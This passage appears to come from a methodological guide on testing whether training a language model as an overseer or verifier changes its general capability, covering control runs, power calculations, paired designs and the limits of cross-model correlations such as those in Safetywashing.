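Chen and colleagues ran something close to this test. They gave one copy of each model 400 steps of verification training followed by 600 steps of generation training, and another copy 1,000 steps of generation training. The first copy averaged 21.6% against the second's 20.2% for the smallest model, 29.1% against 28.5% for the middle one, and 38.7% against 38.9% for the largest. Verification training may therefore have given the models a head start, since the first copies scored about as well with 400 fewer steps of generation training. Measuring that head start would require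 comparing them with copies given only the 600 steps of generation training.

### Run the controls

The developer needs to know what caused any change in the score or, if there was no change, that the test could have detected one. Each control run below addresses one alternative explanation.

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same training data with the verdicts shuffled | Any training on these prompts would have had the same effect |
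| The same compute spent on generation training | The score stayed level because this model or benchmark had no room to improve |
| The same solutions without verdicts | The model learned from reading solutions, not from judging them |
| A second model family | The result depends on a peculiarity of one family |
| Problems written after the model's training data ends | The model recalled test problems it had already seen |

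A control with shuffled verdicts is necessary because some models improve even with random rewards. The developer should shuffle the verdicts within each problem, which keeps the same share of "correct" labels, and repeat the run several times because the results vary widely. For the control without verdicts, the developer could give the model the same questions and solutions but reward it for something unrelated to correctness, such as counting the steps.

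Gupta and Joshi recommend a further control, a reward that depends only on the answer's format. It shows how much of a gain comes from learning to present answers the way the grading program expects.

Controls can also reveal a gain that the main result hides. Suppose a model scores 40% before training, 40% after training on real verdicts and 36% after training on shuffled ones. Learning from the real verdicts added 4 points, but general damage from the training cancelled them out, so the training looks neutral. A little more training might repair the damage and leave the gain.

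New problems can still favour the trained model if one AI system wrote both the training data and the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used the same commercial model family to write training material and to translate GSM8K into Greek. The untrained model scored 4.9 points lower on these translations than on human translations, while three fine-tuned versions scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher. The fine-tuned versions had adapted to that model family's style of Greek. Testing on 250 problems translated by people revealed this, which a check for leaked problems would not have done. A developer who trains an overseer on model-written critiques should likewise have people write some of the test.

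### Work out how many problems the test needs

Suppose a model scores 40.0% on 500 problems before training and 41.5% after it. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, as in the simpler of the comparisons that Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.400 \times 0.600}{500} + \frac{0.415 \times 0.585}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

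or about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 7.6. The result therefore shows neither a gain nor neutrality.

To show neutrality, the developer has to rule out a gain as large as the margin. With a one-sided 5% test, the model passes if the observed gain plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. A model that really gained 2 points would then have only a 5% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. For a model with no gain at all to have an 80% chance of passing (80% power), the number of problems must be

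$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\, s}{m}\right)^2$$

where *m* is the margin and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference on one problem. For separate samples, *s* = √(2*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's accuracy. With *p* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.02, this gives about 7,400 problems per model.

Testing both versions on the same problems and comparing their results problem by problem reduces that number, because problems that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. The standard deviation is then about √*d*, where *d* is the share of problems that only one version gets right.

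| Design (40% accuracy, 2-point margin) | *s*² | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 0.48 | 7,400 per model |
| Same problems, versions disagree on 24% | 0.24 | 3,700 |
| Same problems, versions disagree on 12% | 0.12 | 1,900 |
| Same problems, 16 answers to each | 0.06 | 930 |

The 24% comes from a rule of thumb in Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, that the paired variance is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*). The 12% is the median disagreement in Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, mostly between compressed models and their originals. Oversight training may change a model more than compression does, so the developer should measure the disagreement in a small trial first.

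The design in the last row uses averaging to reduce the part of the noise that comes from randomness in a model's answers. Wang found that this part is usually the larger one. The row assumes that it accounts for four-fifths of the 0.24, roughly in line with Wang's results on MATH-500. The design takes more computation, since each version writes almost 15,000 answers, but it needs far fewer new problems, which helps when the problems have to be newer than the model.

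These numbers assume that the true gain is zero. If training raised accuracy by 1 point, which is still within the margin, the test needs four times as many problems because the true gain is only 1 point below the limit. Halving the margin when the true gain is zero also quadruples the number of problems. Showing that accuracy did not fall by 2 points either takes about 39% more problems for the same power, an increase that Singh's tables for two-sided claims do not include.

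Related problems also provide less information than independent ones. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large after accounting for which questions shared a passage. If a developer makes 1,000 test problems by rewording 100 originals, the effective sample size may be closer to 100 than to 1,000.

If a claim comes without a margin, a reader can calculate the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) takes this approach. For the 500-problem example, the margin is 1.5 + 1.645 × 3.1, or about 6.6 points. The data therefore support the claim that training raised accuracy by less than 6.6 points, which is much weaker than the claim that training left capability unchanged.

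The developer should also report how many problems went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 GSM8K problems and found that their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points. But 9.1% of all the problems went from right to wrong between the first version and the second, and 8.5% went the other way.

A model's total score could stay about the same after oversight training even if the model really improved on one kind of problem and got worse on another. Some of these changes are just random variation between answers, which we can estimate by comparing two runs of the untrained model.

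### Why a correlation across models is not enough

An older check needs no training run. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on a set of capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If *B*<sub>ij</sub> is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w*<sub>j</sub> is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

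$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$$

3. Calculate the rank correlation, across models, between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark.

This one component accounted for 71% of the variation in 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. The correlation was 0.78 for GPQA and 0.89 for QuALITY (questions about long passages), both of which researchers had used in scalable oversight experiments. Ren and colleagues concluded that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. But both benchmarks test how well models answer questions, so these correlations provide little evidence about how well a model checks someone else's answers.

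Later work found that such correlations depend heavily on the metric and the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) included R-Judge, a benchmark closer to real oversight, in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and judges whether they are unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with MMLU scores. The share of safe records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16, down from 0.85 for the first nine models tested. A low correlation is also weak evidence of independence, since a related test with 19 models could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62.

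Even a precise correlation between two skills across existing models would not show what one training run did, because training can change the skills together or separately whatever the correlation. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, one of its authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models and benchmarks researchers choose.

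*Safetywashing* reports that the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. Ren and colleagues accept that the score may still isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they doubt that a norm of holding the model constant would last, because follow-up work tends to ignore such norms. A developer testing one overseer already has the untrained model, however, and can compare it with the trained one. The correlation across models is still useful for choosing benchmarks, because a higher score on an oversight benchmark that closely tracks capability is hard to interpret.

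### Signs that a claim of neutrality is unsupported

The easiest warning sign to spot is a results table with no row for the model before oversight training. A comparison with another trained model can't replace that row, because training may have changed the capability of both.

A model will almost always appear unchanged on a saturated benchmark. If it already scores 99%, its score can rise by only one point, so it would pass with a 2-point margin however much its ability improved. A benchmark on which the model scores close to zero can also hide progress. The generation-training control exposes both problems, because deliberately training the model to improve would not raise its score either.

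A change of format can hide a gain on any benchmark. An overseer trained to write verdicts may stop putting its final answer where the grading program looks for it. If its true accuracy rises from 40% to 46% but the program now misses 13% of its right answers, its measured accuracy is still 40%. There is reason to suspect this if the report doesn't say how many answers the program failed to read, or if scores fell sharply on easy problems. Grading a sample by hand and showing the model a few worked examples in the prompt are easy ways to check.

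Results from a single model family support a claim about that family at most. A Qwen model may show no capability gain from verification training because it had already learned the relevant skills, and a Llama model given the same data might still improve. The developer of one overseer can limit the claim to that model, but anyone who recommends the training method to others needs to repeat the test on a second family.
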